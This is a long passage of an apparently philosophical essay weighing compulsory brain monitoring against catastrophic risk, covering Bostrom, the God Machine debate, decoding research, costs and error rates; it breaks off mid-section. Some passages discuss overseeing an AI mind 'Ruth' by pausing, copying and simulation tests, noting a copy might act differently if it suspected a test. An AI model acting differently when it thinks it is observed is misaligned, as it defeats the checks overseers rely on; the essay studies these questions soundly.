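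Even without a brain sensor, the freedom tag would reveal a great deal about Daniel's plans. Its cameras would record what he typed and what appeared on his screens, so officials wouldn't need to break his encryption. If he discussed an attack with a friend, looked up instructions or wrote about it in a diary, an officer could find out. A brain monitor would add protection only by catching plots that the tag missed.

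The system would also need to cover every country. Bostrom thinks that if a single malicious act could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to monitor its citizens, for instance because its constitution protects privacy. Presumably more states would refuse to read their citizens' brains than to make them wear cameras.

### When reading minds would add protection

According to Bostrom, whether surveillance can stop an attack depends on how long the attack takes to carry out, how observable the actions are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour we don't want to prohibit. He is discussing outward surveillance, but the same three factors help determine when brain monitoring would add anything. It could help only if the preparations are too quick or look too ordinary for cameras to give enough warning.

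The brain monitor must also give its own warning in time. This depends on three durations:

- *R* is the time the police need to respond.
- *V* is the time from the first outward sign that distinguishes the attack from innocent behaviour until the attack happens.
- *M* is the time from when the attacker forms an intention that a device could read until the attack happens.

Cameras are enough if *V* is at least as long as *R*. Brain monitoring adds protection only if *V* < *R* ≤ *M*. If *M* is also shorter than *R*, even a perfect brain monitor would alert the police too late to stop the attack.

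Easy nukes don't meet this condition. Suppose Daniel spends three weeks planning to blow up his city. On the last day he takes four hours to assemble the metal, glass and battery. Nobody has an innocent reason to build this, so the software can flag it soon after he starts, and the police need only an hour to reach him. A brain monitor could warn them three weeks earlier, but they would stop him without it.

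We have to change the physics again to find a scenario that meets the condition. Suppose the kind of electric heater that billions of people have at home explodes like a nuclear bomb if someone turns its dial in a certain sequence. The newspapers have printed the sequence, so knowing it isn't suspicious. Daniel again plans for three weeks, but he tells nobody and writes nothing down. Then he spends ten seconds turning the dial. On camera he looks like a man adjusting the heating. Until it is too late, only his intention distinguishes him from his neighbours, and a device that could read it might save the city.

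If Daniel turned the dial on impulse, neither device would help. With these invented numbers, the three cases compare as follows:

| Scenario | Warning from intention (*M*) | Warning from behaviour (*V*) | Police response (*R*) | What could stop him |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Glass bomb | 3 weeks | 4 hours | 1 hour | Cameras |
| Heater, planned | 3 weeks | 10 seconds | 1 hour | A brain monitor |
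| Heater, on impulse | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 hour | Neither |

The case for brain monitoring holds only if Daniel works alone and in silence, nearly everyone has the means of destruction, and the government can't recall the heaters in time. In more realistic cases, fewer people usually have the means. A technician who handles a dangerous pathogen might be able to steal some while appearing to do ordinary work. That could be a reason to monitor the technician, or to require that a colleague always be present, but not to monitor Daniel if he is a postman. Bostrom points out that a new black-ball technology might require special skills and equipment for the first few years, when closer screening of job applicants at certain laboratories could gain time.

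The condition is also a problem for the weak version of the proposal, which requires outside evidence before the state may read Daniel's brain, because the heater case has none. The weak version could help if his behaviour gave an early but ambiguous sign. For example, if 200 people ordered a part that had both a harmless use and a catastrophic one, a court might allow investigators to check which buyers meant harm. To catch someone who gives no sign at all, the state would have to read everyone's intentions continuously, as in the strong version. The argument from catastrophe therefore gives much less support to the weak version, which most people would find easier to accept.

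If Ruth runs a thousand times faster than Daniel, she can do three weeks of planning in about thirty minutes, and police who need an hour will arrive too late. But an overseer could pause her immediately, which nobody can do to Daniel, or delay her outgoing messages until someone had checked them. A state that cared only about safety would set different rules for the two siblings, according to what each could do and how quickly someone could stop them.

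### The God Machine

To stop Daniel from turning the dial on impulse, a system would have to act within seconds, perhaps by changing his mind. The God Machine, a thought experiment introduced by Savulescu and Persson (2012) in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, would change his mind whether he acted on impulse or planned for three weeks.

The risk of catastrophe also motivated Persson and Savulescu's wider project. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they claimed that people can now wipe out life on Earth and that traditional moral education probably can't make them moral enough to ensure that nobody does. They therefore want scientists to look for biological ways of making people more moral. Harris had already argued, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), that the only reliable methods for the foreseeable future are socialization, education, parental supervision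 and improvements to thinking in general.

Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual counts against both sides of that dispute, because making most people more moral would still leave some who weren't. The God Machine avoids this problem because it blocks harmful decisions and so doesn't need to improve anyone's character.

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the main defence of the machine, from Savulescu and Persson. They argue that the law already denies us the freedom to commit serious crimes, and that the machine would make those crimes impossible. If that is a loss, they think the absence of victims outweighs it. The review also quotes a critic, Bronstein, who questions whether moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

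Harris called the machine "horrific" in his book *How to Be Good* and compared living under it to selling oneself into slavery. He also objected that it would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2016 that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, that laws restrict us too, and that citizens of a decent state aren't slaves. They admitted that the machine goes further than the law, which people can break, but thought the horror of the acts it prevents justifies this.

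Persson and Savulescu also use an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a mechanism in your brain would make you decide to do the right thing if you were ever about to decide to do something wrong, but it never operates because you decide to do the right thing for your own reasons. You still seem to deserve praise, because you reasoned just as someone without the mechanism might have. Similarly, Persson and Savulescu think you stay in a room freely if you choose to stay and don't know that the door is locked. If they are right, people who never set out to commit murder act just as freely under the God Machine as they would without it.

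Harris responded in *Moral Blindness* that we can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If the government secretly cancels your passport, you are no longer free to travel, even if you never go to the airport. Many seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they want to end their lives. If someone secretly replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, they would lose that option even if they never tried to use it.

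These examples show that people can lose a freedom without noticing, but not that someone who stays at home for her own reasons, unaware that her passport is invalid, deserves less credit for staying. And even if everyone loses the freedom to commit murder, Persson and Savulescu can reply that this freedom is worth very little compared with the victims' lives.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* distinguishes restricting people's freedom of action from improving their motives. Someone whose freedom is restricted might still have immoral motives but be unable to act on them. Police who intervened because of a brain reading would leave Daniel's motives unchanged, so they would presumably have to keep watching him.

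*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine makes sense given established views of how beliefs, desires and intentions lead to action. The heater case suggests one difficulty. If the machine erased only Daniel's intention, he would still want to destroy the city and know how to do it, so he might form the same intention a minute later. Erasing the desire and knowledge too would change much more than one decision. A device that only reads intentions avoids this difficulty, but it still depends on Daniel having a settled intention before he acts.

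Other objections apply even to a system that only reads thoughts. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that freedom also depends on how much power other people have over us. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a slave whose kind master never interferes with him still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The God Machine's techniques could likewise control motives that have nothing to do with murder, so Sparrow concludes that it dominates even people who never trigger it. An agency that could read everyone's intentions and send the police would have a similar power, but would use arrests instead of altering brains.

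An elected assembly with real control over the machine, as Persson and Savulescu suggest, would reduce this domination. But they would limit that control with two permanent lists, one of acts the machine must prevent, such as killing innocent people, and one of acts it must allow. If members of the assembly were about to decide to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere. They defend this limit by pointing out that democracies make mistakes. The limit might protect people from a bad assembly, but it would also give whoever wrote the lists permanent power over everyone who came later.

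Harris doubts that the lists would restrain the machine, because he thinks it would have to be able to think for itself. In *Moral Blindness* he imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and then engineering all future children to lack both.

Persson and Savulescu answer the privacy objection by comparing the machine to the Christian God. Billions of people believe that God knows all their thoughts but don't accuse him of violating their privacy. If omniscience did violate a right to privacy, an omniscient God couldn't be perfectly good. Persson and Savulescu suggest that perhaps we should therefore reject the right. They respond to the objection that believers trust God but wouldn't trust a machine by saying that a God who allows people to torture children isn't obviously more trustworthy.

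This comparison does little to justify monitoring Daniel. It gives people who don't believe in such a God no reason to accept the monitoring, and believers can object that the agency, unlike God, reports what it knows to the police.

### Doubts about the need for surveillance

Bostrom says the strength of his reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts this hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which is that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. He points out that we can't test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies.

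Nielsen nevertheless takes the danger seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Nobody there would have seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd until chemists learned to start one with a little oxygen and a spark. The fire might then spread across the sand and consume everything. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, but the example makes it plausible that we too could be unaware of some simple way to cause a disaster.

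The probability that brain monitoring would help is lower than the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a Type-1 vulnerability, and that one in ten such vulnerabilities would allow attacks that cameras would miss but a brain monitor could catch in time. That person should think brain monitoring has a 3 per cent chance of adding the protection its supporters promise. That chance might still matter a great deal when billions of lives are at stake, but there would be a 97 per cent chance that everyone had given up their mental privacy without gaining that protection.

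Defensive technology is an alternative in some of these cases. Nielsen argues that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire is much easier to deal with where there are fire-retardant materials, firefighting institutions and suitable laws. Whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Bostrom also recommends developing protective technologies, such as better disease monitoring and air filtration, faster than dangerous ones.

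Defences have an advantage over surveillance when an attack is hard to foresee, because they don't require anyone to identify the attacker. An air filter works even if the plotter tells no one, and it can also help after a laboratory accident. But Bostrom warns that adequate protection against some dangers may be much harder to develop than the means of destruction, and there may be none against nuclear weapons. Nielsen adds that markets tend to undersupply safety because it is often a public good.

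Surveillance could also cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. In a note, he describes a special case of Type 2a in which rulers kill a very large part of their own populations to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually harm the rulers too, by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. A centralised AI police force that could suppress all resistance, together with robots that could replace human workers, would weaken those deterrents. He adds that in many such scenarios rulers would also have less to gain from killing people.

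Brain monitoring would weaken the restraints further. Suppose a general decides to overthrow a genocidal ruler, tells nobody, does his normal job for three weeks, and then acts within minutes. As with Daniel and the heater, cameras wouldn't catch him in time, but the ruler's brain monitoring would. So monitoring would add the most protection against the kind of secret plan that might be the last defence against a tyrant.

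Sparrow raises what he calls a "bootstrapping" problem for moral enhancement, which also applies to brain monitoring. If people can't be trusted with the dangerous technologies they already have, it isn't clear why we should trust them or their institutions with power over minds. He thinks a society would first need stronger democratic institutions, better regulation at home and abroad, and educated citizens who could resist demagogues. A society with these might be able to deal with its other dangers without controlling anyone's mind.

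Bostrom responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that waiting also has risks. Someone could publish an easy method of mass destruction and leave governments only hours or days to respond, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments might therefore build one in advance and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes Sanchez's warning about compulsory cameras in homes. For many years, officials might switch the cameras on only with a warrant, but then people with worse intentions might come to power. The weak version of the proposal is similar but uses brain sensors instead of cameras.

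Even so, Bostrom suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis. This seems plausible for cameras, which a frightened government could install quickly anyway, but less so for brain monitors. A government probably couldn't produce billions of working devices in a hurry without years of preparation, so a society that doesn't build them in advance leaves less for a tyrant to take over.

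Better design might make surveillance less dangerous. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", under which several independent parties would have to agree before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they needed. Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems developed with little outside oversight, because this means designers haven't yet tried many obvious improvements.

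Such guarantees would be especially hard to give for brain monitoring. The software would have to detect Daniel's intention to destroy a city in recordings that might also reveal many of his other intentions. A later government with access to the same recordings could train the software to look for people who intend to organise a strike.

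## What brain devices can read, and from whom

The heater case involved a hypothetical device that could tell from Daniel's brain activity that he meant to destroy a city, and nobody has built one. Researchers can decode some language, and to a lesser extent some images, from volunteers who usually spent hours helping to train the software. A mandate could make Daniel as easy to read as Ruth only if those results also held for a man who hasn't volunteered and isn't doing a set task.

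### How a decoder works

Suppose researchers want to use Daniel's brain activity to reconstruct what he types. They first record him while he types sentences they already know. Then they match each stretch of the recording to the letter or word he was typing, and train a model to find patterns linking the signal to the text. Finally, they run the model on a recording of him typing a new sentence and compare the output with what he typed.

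Researchers need the known sentences as much as the recording device, because without them they would have hours of signals and nothing to match the signals with. In a listening experiment they know what Daniel heard, and in a speech experiment they know what they asked him to say, but they have no such record of what he thinks about on the bus.

Some decoders convert brain signals directly into text. In Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2, described in *Text Without Typing*, one model extracts characters from the brain activity, another converts them into words, and a language model corrects the result. Other decoders start from candidate text and check it against the brain recording. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained a model to predict how a person's brain would respond to given words. Their software then generated many word sequences and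 kept those whose predicted responses best matched the real recording.

Devices that turn brain activity into words on a screen can have quite different abilities. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes picking the right candidate from a list, transcribing someone's exact words, and reconstructing the general meaning, and for this reason does not pool scores from different tasks. A system that can pick the right sentence out of 20 may be useless for a sentence that isn't on the list.

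### Which devices Daniel could wear

Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, review the main recording methods and find that each gives up something important:

| Device | What it measures | Main weakness | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity, through the scalp | Poor spatial detail; eye and muscle movements interfere | A cap or headset |
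| fNIRS | Blood changes near the surface, using light | Too slow to follow rapid speech | A cap or headset |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Limited spatial detail; surroundings interfere | Sitting still in a shielded room |
| fMRI | Blood changes throughout the brain | Blurs together several seconds of activity | Lying still in a large scanner |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | Activity of groups of neurons | Can't pick out single neurons | Surgery |
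| Electrodes in brain tissue | Firing of small groups of neurons | Covers a tiny area; the signal can degrade | Surgery |

The devices Daniel could wear to work pick up the least. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), which introduced the first version of Brain2Qwerty, compared MEG and EEG on the same task. Its 35 healthy volunteers briefly memorised sentences and typed them. On average, the system got 32 per cent of the characters wrong with MEG and 67 per cent with EEG.

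EEG does better on easier tasks. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) mentions a system that could classify 20 common Turkish sentences with high accuracy, but notes that so few sentences aren't much use for daily communication. The system would be even less useful to an agency looking for plots, because Daniel's thoughts are unlikely to match any of the 20 sentences.

MEG may become more portable. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required* notes that volunteers in the first Brain2Qwerty study had to sit still for long periods in a shielded room. Meta's researchers hope to switch to sensors that work at room temperature, and The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that the system performed nearly as well with half the sensors. Researchers would still have to show that a portable MEG helmet works on someone walking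 down a street full of cars and phones.

Electrodes inside the skull record brain signals far more clearly than non-invasive devices do, with signal quality orders of magnitude higher according to *MEG-XL* (2026). The best evidence about silent thought therefore comes from a few people with implants.

### Silent speech from four people with implants

Inner speech is talking silently to oneself. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) looked for it in four people with severe speech loss. Three had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and one had had a stroke. Each had two to six small electrode arrays in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

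The researchers first tested seven short words, so guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. In one participant, a simple classifier identified the word correctly in 97.9 per cent of trials when she tried to say it aloud, and in 72.6 per cent when she only imagined saying it. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted speech, but weaker.

Three participants then silently spoke whole sentences the researchers had shown them, while a decoder produced text in real time. The researchers had trained it on up to an hour of each person's inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of words one would have to change, add or delete to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two participants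 also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent.

The participants in these studies were trying to make themselves understood. To test whether a device could pick up inner speech that nobody had asked for, the researchers had two participants count coloured shapes in a grid. The numbers in the decoder's output tended to rise during a trial, as they would if the person were silently counting.

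Unprompted sentences were much harder to decode. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when they asked them to clear their minds, but the sentences were "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". The researchers add that better recording technology may make it possible to accurately decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought.

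To keep inner speech private, they also tried training the decoder to treat it as silence and, separately, requiring a silent password to switch decoding on. The system handled the password correctly 98.75 per cent of the time in one participant. Both safeguards depend on whoever configures the software, and a monitoring agency would leave them out. They also found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech worked better than chance on inner speech, so the agency could train a decoder on what people try to say aloud and then use it on their inner speech.

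### Stories and typing without surgery

In the best-known attempt to decode language without surgery, researchers in Austin announced an fMRI decoder in 2023 that could recover the gist of stories people heard or imagined telling, and describe some events in silent videos they watched. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the decoder wasn't practical outside the laboratory. Each participant had to lie in a scanner for about 16 hours to train it, and it worked only on the person who had trained it.

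Tang and Huth later reduced the training time. They decoded each of three people using models trained on the other two, who had each listened to ten hours of stories. To translate between brains, they compared how people responded to the same stories or silent films. After a person watched 70 minutes of silent film, the decoder's output for a new story matched the story's meaning at 8.3 standard deviations above chance, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data.

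Those numbers show that the match wasn't luck, but they don't measure what share of the words was right. For fMRI decoders, that share can be tiny. The Decoder cites an earlier fMRI study with word error rates of 92 to 94 per cent. An output can be recognisably about the right subject while nearly every word is wrong. That may be enough to help a patient communicate, but it would be a weak basis for arresting someone.

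Airhart (2025) reports in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that the published version of this work needs about an hour in the scanner. Huth takes the success with silent films to mean that the decoder picks up something above the level of language. A peer reviewer of a separate study, *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, was more cautious about such results because people may picture what they read or silently describe what they see, and either habit would make brain activity from reading and seeing overlap.

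The Austin decoder produces similar text whether someone hears a story, imagines telling it or watches it on a screen. This is a problem for anyone looking for criminal plots. If Daniel spends his evening with a thriller about a bomber, an accurate decoder would output a story about a bomber, even if he has no plans to bomb anything.

Transferring decoders between people also has limits. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that adding data per person improved decoding more than adding people did. An hour of film might give an agency a rough decoder for Daniel, but a good one would probably still need a lot of his own data.

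The largest recent gains have come from decoding what people type. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people with MEG for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. Their system, the second version of Brain2Qwerty, had an average word error rate of 39 per cent. For the best participant the rate was 22 per cent, and about half of that person's sentences were decoded with at most one wrong word. Systems with implants get error rates below 2 per cent for typing, according to The Decoder.

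Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the new system capable of real-time decoding, but The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) says it can't work in real time, and The Decoder says it doesn't yet. A delay is a nuisance for a patient, but police trying to prevent an attack might need the output within minutes.

A more basic limit is that the signal comes mainly from the part of the brain that moves the fingers. The participants heard a sentence, paused and typed it, and the system reconstructed their hand movements. This could still help people who can't move, since Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) describes a device that decodes attempted typing. But a state that wants to know what Daniel types could log his keyboard, which is cheaper and more accurate.

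The newest results on heard speech are also more modest than the phrase "brain-to-text" suggests. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026), a technical report from Uploading Inc, describes a system that ranks candidate words by how well they fit a MEG recording. The right word was among the top ten 64 per cent of the time, averaged so that common and rare words count equally. The word task in *LibriBrain100* (2026), the dataset behind this test, uses a vocabulary of 50 words, so ten random picks would include the right one 20 per cent of the time. The system clearly extracts information from the signal, but it can't yet reliably identify which word someone heard.

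### When the language model does the talking

A language model is useful in a decoder because it knows which sentences people are likely to produce. In simplified form, the decoder looks for the text with the highest value of

p(text | signal) ∝ p(signal | text) × p(text).

The first term on the right measures how well a sentence fits the brain recording. The second is the probability that a language model gives the sentence without using the recording. The first term mostly determines the decoder's output when the recording is clear. But if the recording is mostly noise, many sentences fit it about equally well, and the decoder outputs whichever of them the language model gives the highest probability.

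Suppose Daniel silently says "I'll plant the bomb", and the recording fits this sentence 20 times better than "I'll plant the bulb". If the decoder's language model rates "bulb" as 1,000 times more likely than "bomb", the decoder will favour "bulb" by 50 to 1. An agency could correct for this by training the language model on the words of terrorists until it rated "bomb" as ten times more likely than "bulb". But the decoder would then favour "bomb" by 5 to 1 even for a gardener whose recording fitted "bulb" twice as well. These numbers are invented, but any decoder that relies on a language model has to trade missed threats against false alarms.

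Brain2Qwerty v2 shows the effect with real data. The Decoder gives average error rates for three versions of the system:

| What corrects the output | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 55% | 28% |
| Statistics about common letter sequences | 43% | 26% |
| A fine-tuned language model | 39% | 31% |

The language model got more words right but more characters wrong. When the signal is poor, it tends to produce a grammatical sentence that has little to do with what the person typed, and an inspector who saw only that sentence would have no reason to doubt it. For the participant with the worst results, the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the target was "cars are not allowed on this road".

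One useful control is therefore to compare the output with and without the language model. Another is to withhold the correct text from the model during testing. Some EEG studies instead used "teacher forcing" in their tests, which gives the model the correct earlier words as it predicts the next one. A model given "cars are not allowed on this" can predict "road" without any brain data. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that claims to decode unrestricted text from EEG remain disputed partly for this reason.

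Timing can also inflate a decoder's score. Recordings of neighbouring words overlap, and a decoder that processes the words together can exploit the overlap. To rule this out, *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) built 200 test sentences, such as requests for water, from separately recorded brain responses to single words. Kunz and colleagues took a similar precaution in their counting task. An ordinary language model would favour "three" after "two", so they used one that predicted each number independently of the last.

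Perhaps the most revealing control is to run the whole decoding system on scrambled brain data. In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) report that researchers have produced convincing pictures from randomised recordings by generating many and selecting the best. If scrambling the recording barely changes the quality of the output, the output came mostly from the generator. Any agency should have to run this test before acting on a decoded sentence or picture.

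### Words, pictures and plans

Brain devices can read some kinds of thought better than others. The evidence is strongest for attempted speech, which implants can decode well enough to give people a usable way to talk. Kunz and colleagues have also shown that implants can pick up inner speech when someone deliberately produces it. The evidence is weaker for remembered pictures, and it comes from people in fMRI scanners.

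A review by Zhang, Liang and Zhou found that whenever researchers had scored a reconstruction of a mental image against a real image, the person had seen that image before. This is partly because researchers have nothing to compare a reconstruction with when someone imagines, for example, a ruined city they have never seen. The review also compared published scores for five decoders, which did between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points worse on recalled pictures than on pictures the person was looking at.

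For preventing catastrophe, the most important thing to detect is a settled intention to act, and no known experiment has decoded one like Daniel's in the heater case. In laboratory studies that predict which of two buttons a volunteer is about to press, the experimenter sets up the choice and observes it seconds later. Daniel's plan lasts three weeks, and for most of that time he isn't thinking about it. He may be asleep or doing his tax return and still fully intend to turn the dial on Friday. A device that decodes his current thoughts would detect the intention only when he was thinking about it.

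The "motor-intent" signal that Kunz and colleagues describe distinguishes trying to say a word from imagining saying it, and is unrelated to plans of this kind. Another of their experiments comes closer to reading such plans. A participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited, electrodes in a speech area carried information about all three directions, so a device could partly tell what she was about to do.

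When the researchers showed her the same kind of sequence as lines instead of arrows, they could no longer decode it above chance, even though she still had to remember the movements and prepare to make them. She probably remembered the arrows by silently repeating something like "up, right, up", and the lines by picturing them. If so, the electrodes had picked up only the words she used to remember her plan.

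If Daniel rehearses the sequence for the heater dial as "left, left, right", an implant in the right place might detect it. The same implant might miss the plan if he pictures his hand turning the dial. Electrodes elsewhere could perhaps detect the picture, but an agency would have to know where to put them. Even a perfect transcript of the words wouldn't show whether he intended to do it or was only afraid that somebody might.

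### How much depends on cooperation

For a decoder to work, a person has to keep still enough for a clean recording, cooperate with the tasks that train the software, and then think in a way the software can use. Daniel could refuse at any of these stages. Airhart says that the improved Austin decoder works only with people who take part in training willingly, and that the results are unusable if they later resist, for instance by thinking about something else.

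A state can punish people who refuse, so "willing" participants may be cooperating only to avoid prison. It can make Daniel sit in a scanner but will find it harder to make him pay attention to the film. If it treats a poor recording as a sign of resistance, it will also punish people whose brains are hard to decode. Results for Brain2Qwerty v2 differed greatly between participants, even though all of them were cooperating.

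Future systems may need less cooperation. Tang and Huth still needed it to align one brain with another, but they point out that people might not realise what they are contributing to. Someone who agrees to watch a silent film in a scanner may not know that the recording will help to decode language. Tang and Huth therefore think it is important to tell people what brain data can reveal and to establish new rights.

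A compulsory headset could also turn daily life into training data. Daniel types emails and talks to his colleagues, and a state that recorded his keyboard and his voice could match both with his brain activity without asking him to do anything. Zhang, Levy and colleagues found that accuracy improves log-linearly with the amount of data, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount of accuracy. Going from 10 to 320 hours takes five doublings. A laboratory would struggle to get 320 hours from a volunteer, but a headset worn for 16 hours a day would collect them in 20 days.

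This is probably the strongest reason to expect that compulsory monitoring would eventually work better than today's experiments suggest. But it combines two findings that nobody has yet shown to hold jointly outside the laboratory. The log-linear trend comes from MEG recordings of people sitting still, and the transfer from attempted to inner speech comes from implants. Neither shows that a cheap headset could decode Daniel's silent thoughts after recording him talk for three weeks.

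Brain signals can reveal some things a person isn't deliberately thinking about. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warn that signals recorded for one purpose may also carry information about a person's identity, tiredness, attention, illness or emotions. Compulsory monitoring might therefore fail to detect plots but still show the state who is tired or upset.

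### Could a mandate make the siblings equal?

Ruth's overseers can read every simulated neuron from a memory dump, so they don't need sensors. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a Neuralink implant with 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons. An fMRI scanner covers Daniel's whole brain, but each measurement averages over a very large number of cells and several seconds.

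Better sensors would narrow that gap, but they wouldn't let anyone rerun Daniel's mind. Ruth's overseers could start a copy of her from the same moment a thousand times and ask a different question each time, and no copy would remember the earlier questions. They could build a huge set of questions matched to brain states without any help from the original Ruth. If a copy tried to resist by thinking about something else, they could restart it from the same moment.

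They could even test an intention without decoding it, by putting a copy of Ruth in a simulated house with a simulated heater and seeing whether the copy turned the dial. The result would be good evidence if the copy didn't suspect a test. Nobody can do this with Daniel, because his brain can't be restored to its state last Tuesday. His brain also changes while they study it. Khajehnejad and colleagues explain that signals from implants drift as tissue reacts, electrodes shift or fail, and the brain adapts, so decoders need regular adjustment.

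A decent society might forbid the overseers to do any of this. If Ruth is a person, so is a copy that thinks and feels just as she does, and a thousand interrogations would mean creating a thousand people to question and then delete. A ban would bring Ruth's exposure closer to Daniel's by relaxing the inspection of Ruth, without requiring Daniel to wear a brain device.

So a mandate could give the siblings the same legal duty to submit to inspection, but it couldn't expose them equally. With current devices, inspectors would get a rough and often wrong account of some of Daniel's words, but would have access to everything in Ruth's mind. In theory, the state could close the gap by scanning Daniel's brain in as much detail as it scanned Ruth's and inspecting the resulting copy. Daniel would have to survive the scan, and the state would have to repeat it constantly, since he and the copy would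 start to diverge as soon as it ended.

The mandate would also create new inequalities among biological humans. Kunz and colleagues note that inner speech probably differs between individuals and may be impossible to decode in some. If so, people who think in sentences would be more exposed than people who think in pictures. Paralysed patients who rely on brain implants to speak might be the most exposed.

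### Paying for eight billion brains

Bostrom estimated that continuous surveillance of everyone in the world with freedom tags would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP, if the cost per person were about US$140 a year. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. His estimate was for cameras, microphones and software, and nobody has shown that a brain device could match that price.

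EEG comes closest to fitting Bostrom's budget of $140 a year. Consumer headsets sell for a few hundred dollars. A $300 headset that lasted five years would cost $60 a year, leaving $80 for repairs, data storage and staff. The hardware might be affordable, but when volunteers typed in a laboratory, two thirds of the characters decoded from EEG were wrong, and consumer headsets usually have fewer sensors than research equipment.

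MEG and fMRI scanners typically cost a million dollars or more. If a scanner costs $2 million and lasts ten years, monitoring one person continuously would cost $200,000 a year, over 1,400 times Bostrom's figure, not counting staff. Periodic checks would be cheaper. A scanner that ran day and night could serve 504 people for 20 minutes a week each, at about $400 per person per year. Covering the whole world this way would take nearly 16 million scanners, and Daniel could still make plans undetected between appointments.

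Training at ten hours of recording per person, as in the second Brain2Qwerty study, would take 80 billion scanner hours, or more than nine million scanners running nonstop for a year. The weak version of the proposal would avoid most of this recording, because a court could send the few people under suspicion to a scanner, but then there would be no reason to make every adult accept a device.

Implants would give the best signal, but almost nobody has one. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that studies with electrodes in brain tissue involve very few people. Probably fewer than a thousand people have ever received an implant for decoding speech or movement. In the inner-speech study, a cable ran from the recording equipment to a connector that passed through the participant's skin.

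The operation can cause bleeding, infection or brain damage. Someone who can no longer speak may reasonably accept those risks for the chance to talk to their family, but Daniel is healthy and would gain only whatever safety the system provided. If one operation in a thousand caused a serious injury, an optimistic rate for brain surgery, giving implants to 8 billion people would seriously injure 8 million of them. Some recipients would also need further operations when their electrodes failed.

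There also aren't enough surgeons. If 50,000 of them each put in one implant every working day, they would complete about 12.5 million operations a year and need 640 years to reach everyone alive today. They would never catch up, because roughly ten times as many babies are born each year. Surgical robots might speed this up a lot, but someone would still have to decide how old children should be when they get the implant.

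## Estimating missed plotters and false alarms

Even if there were enough money and surgeons to give everyone a working device, the devices would make mistakes, and with 8 billion wearers a rare kind of mistake would still affect many people. Anyone judging the proposal has to estimate how many plotters the devices would miss and how many innocent people they would flag.

### From error rates to numbers of people

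The answer depends on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity* (*s*) is the share of plotters whom the device flags.
- The *false-positive rate* (*f*) is the share of innocent people whom it flags.
- The *base rate* (*b*) is the share of everyone screened who are plotters.

Bayes' rule combines them to give the probability that a flagged person really is a plotter:

P(plotter | flag) = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

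The numerator is the share of the population who are plotters and set off the device. The denominator is that share plus the share who are innocent and set it off.

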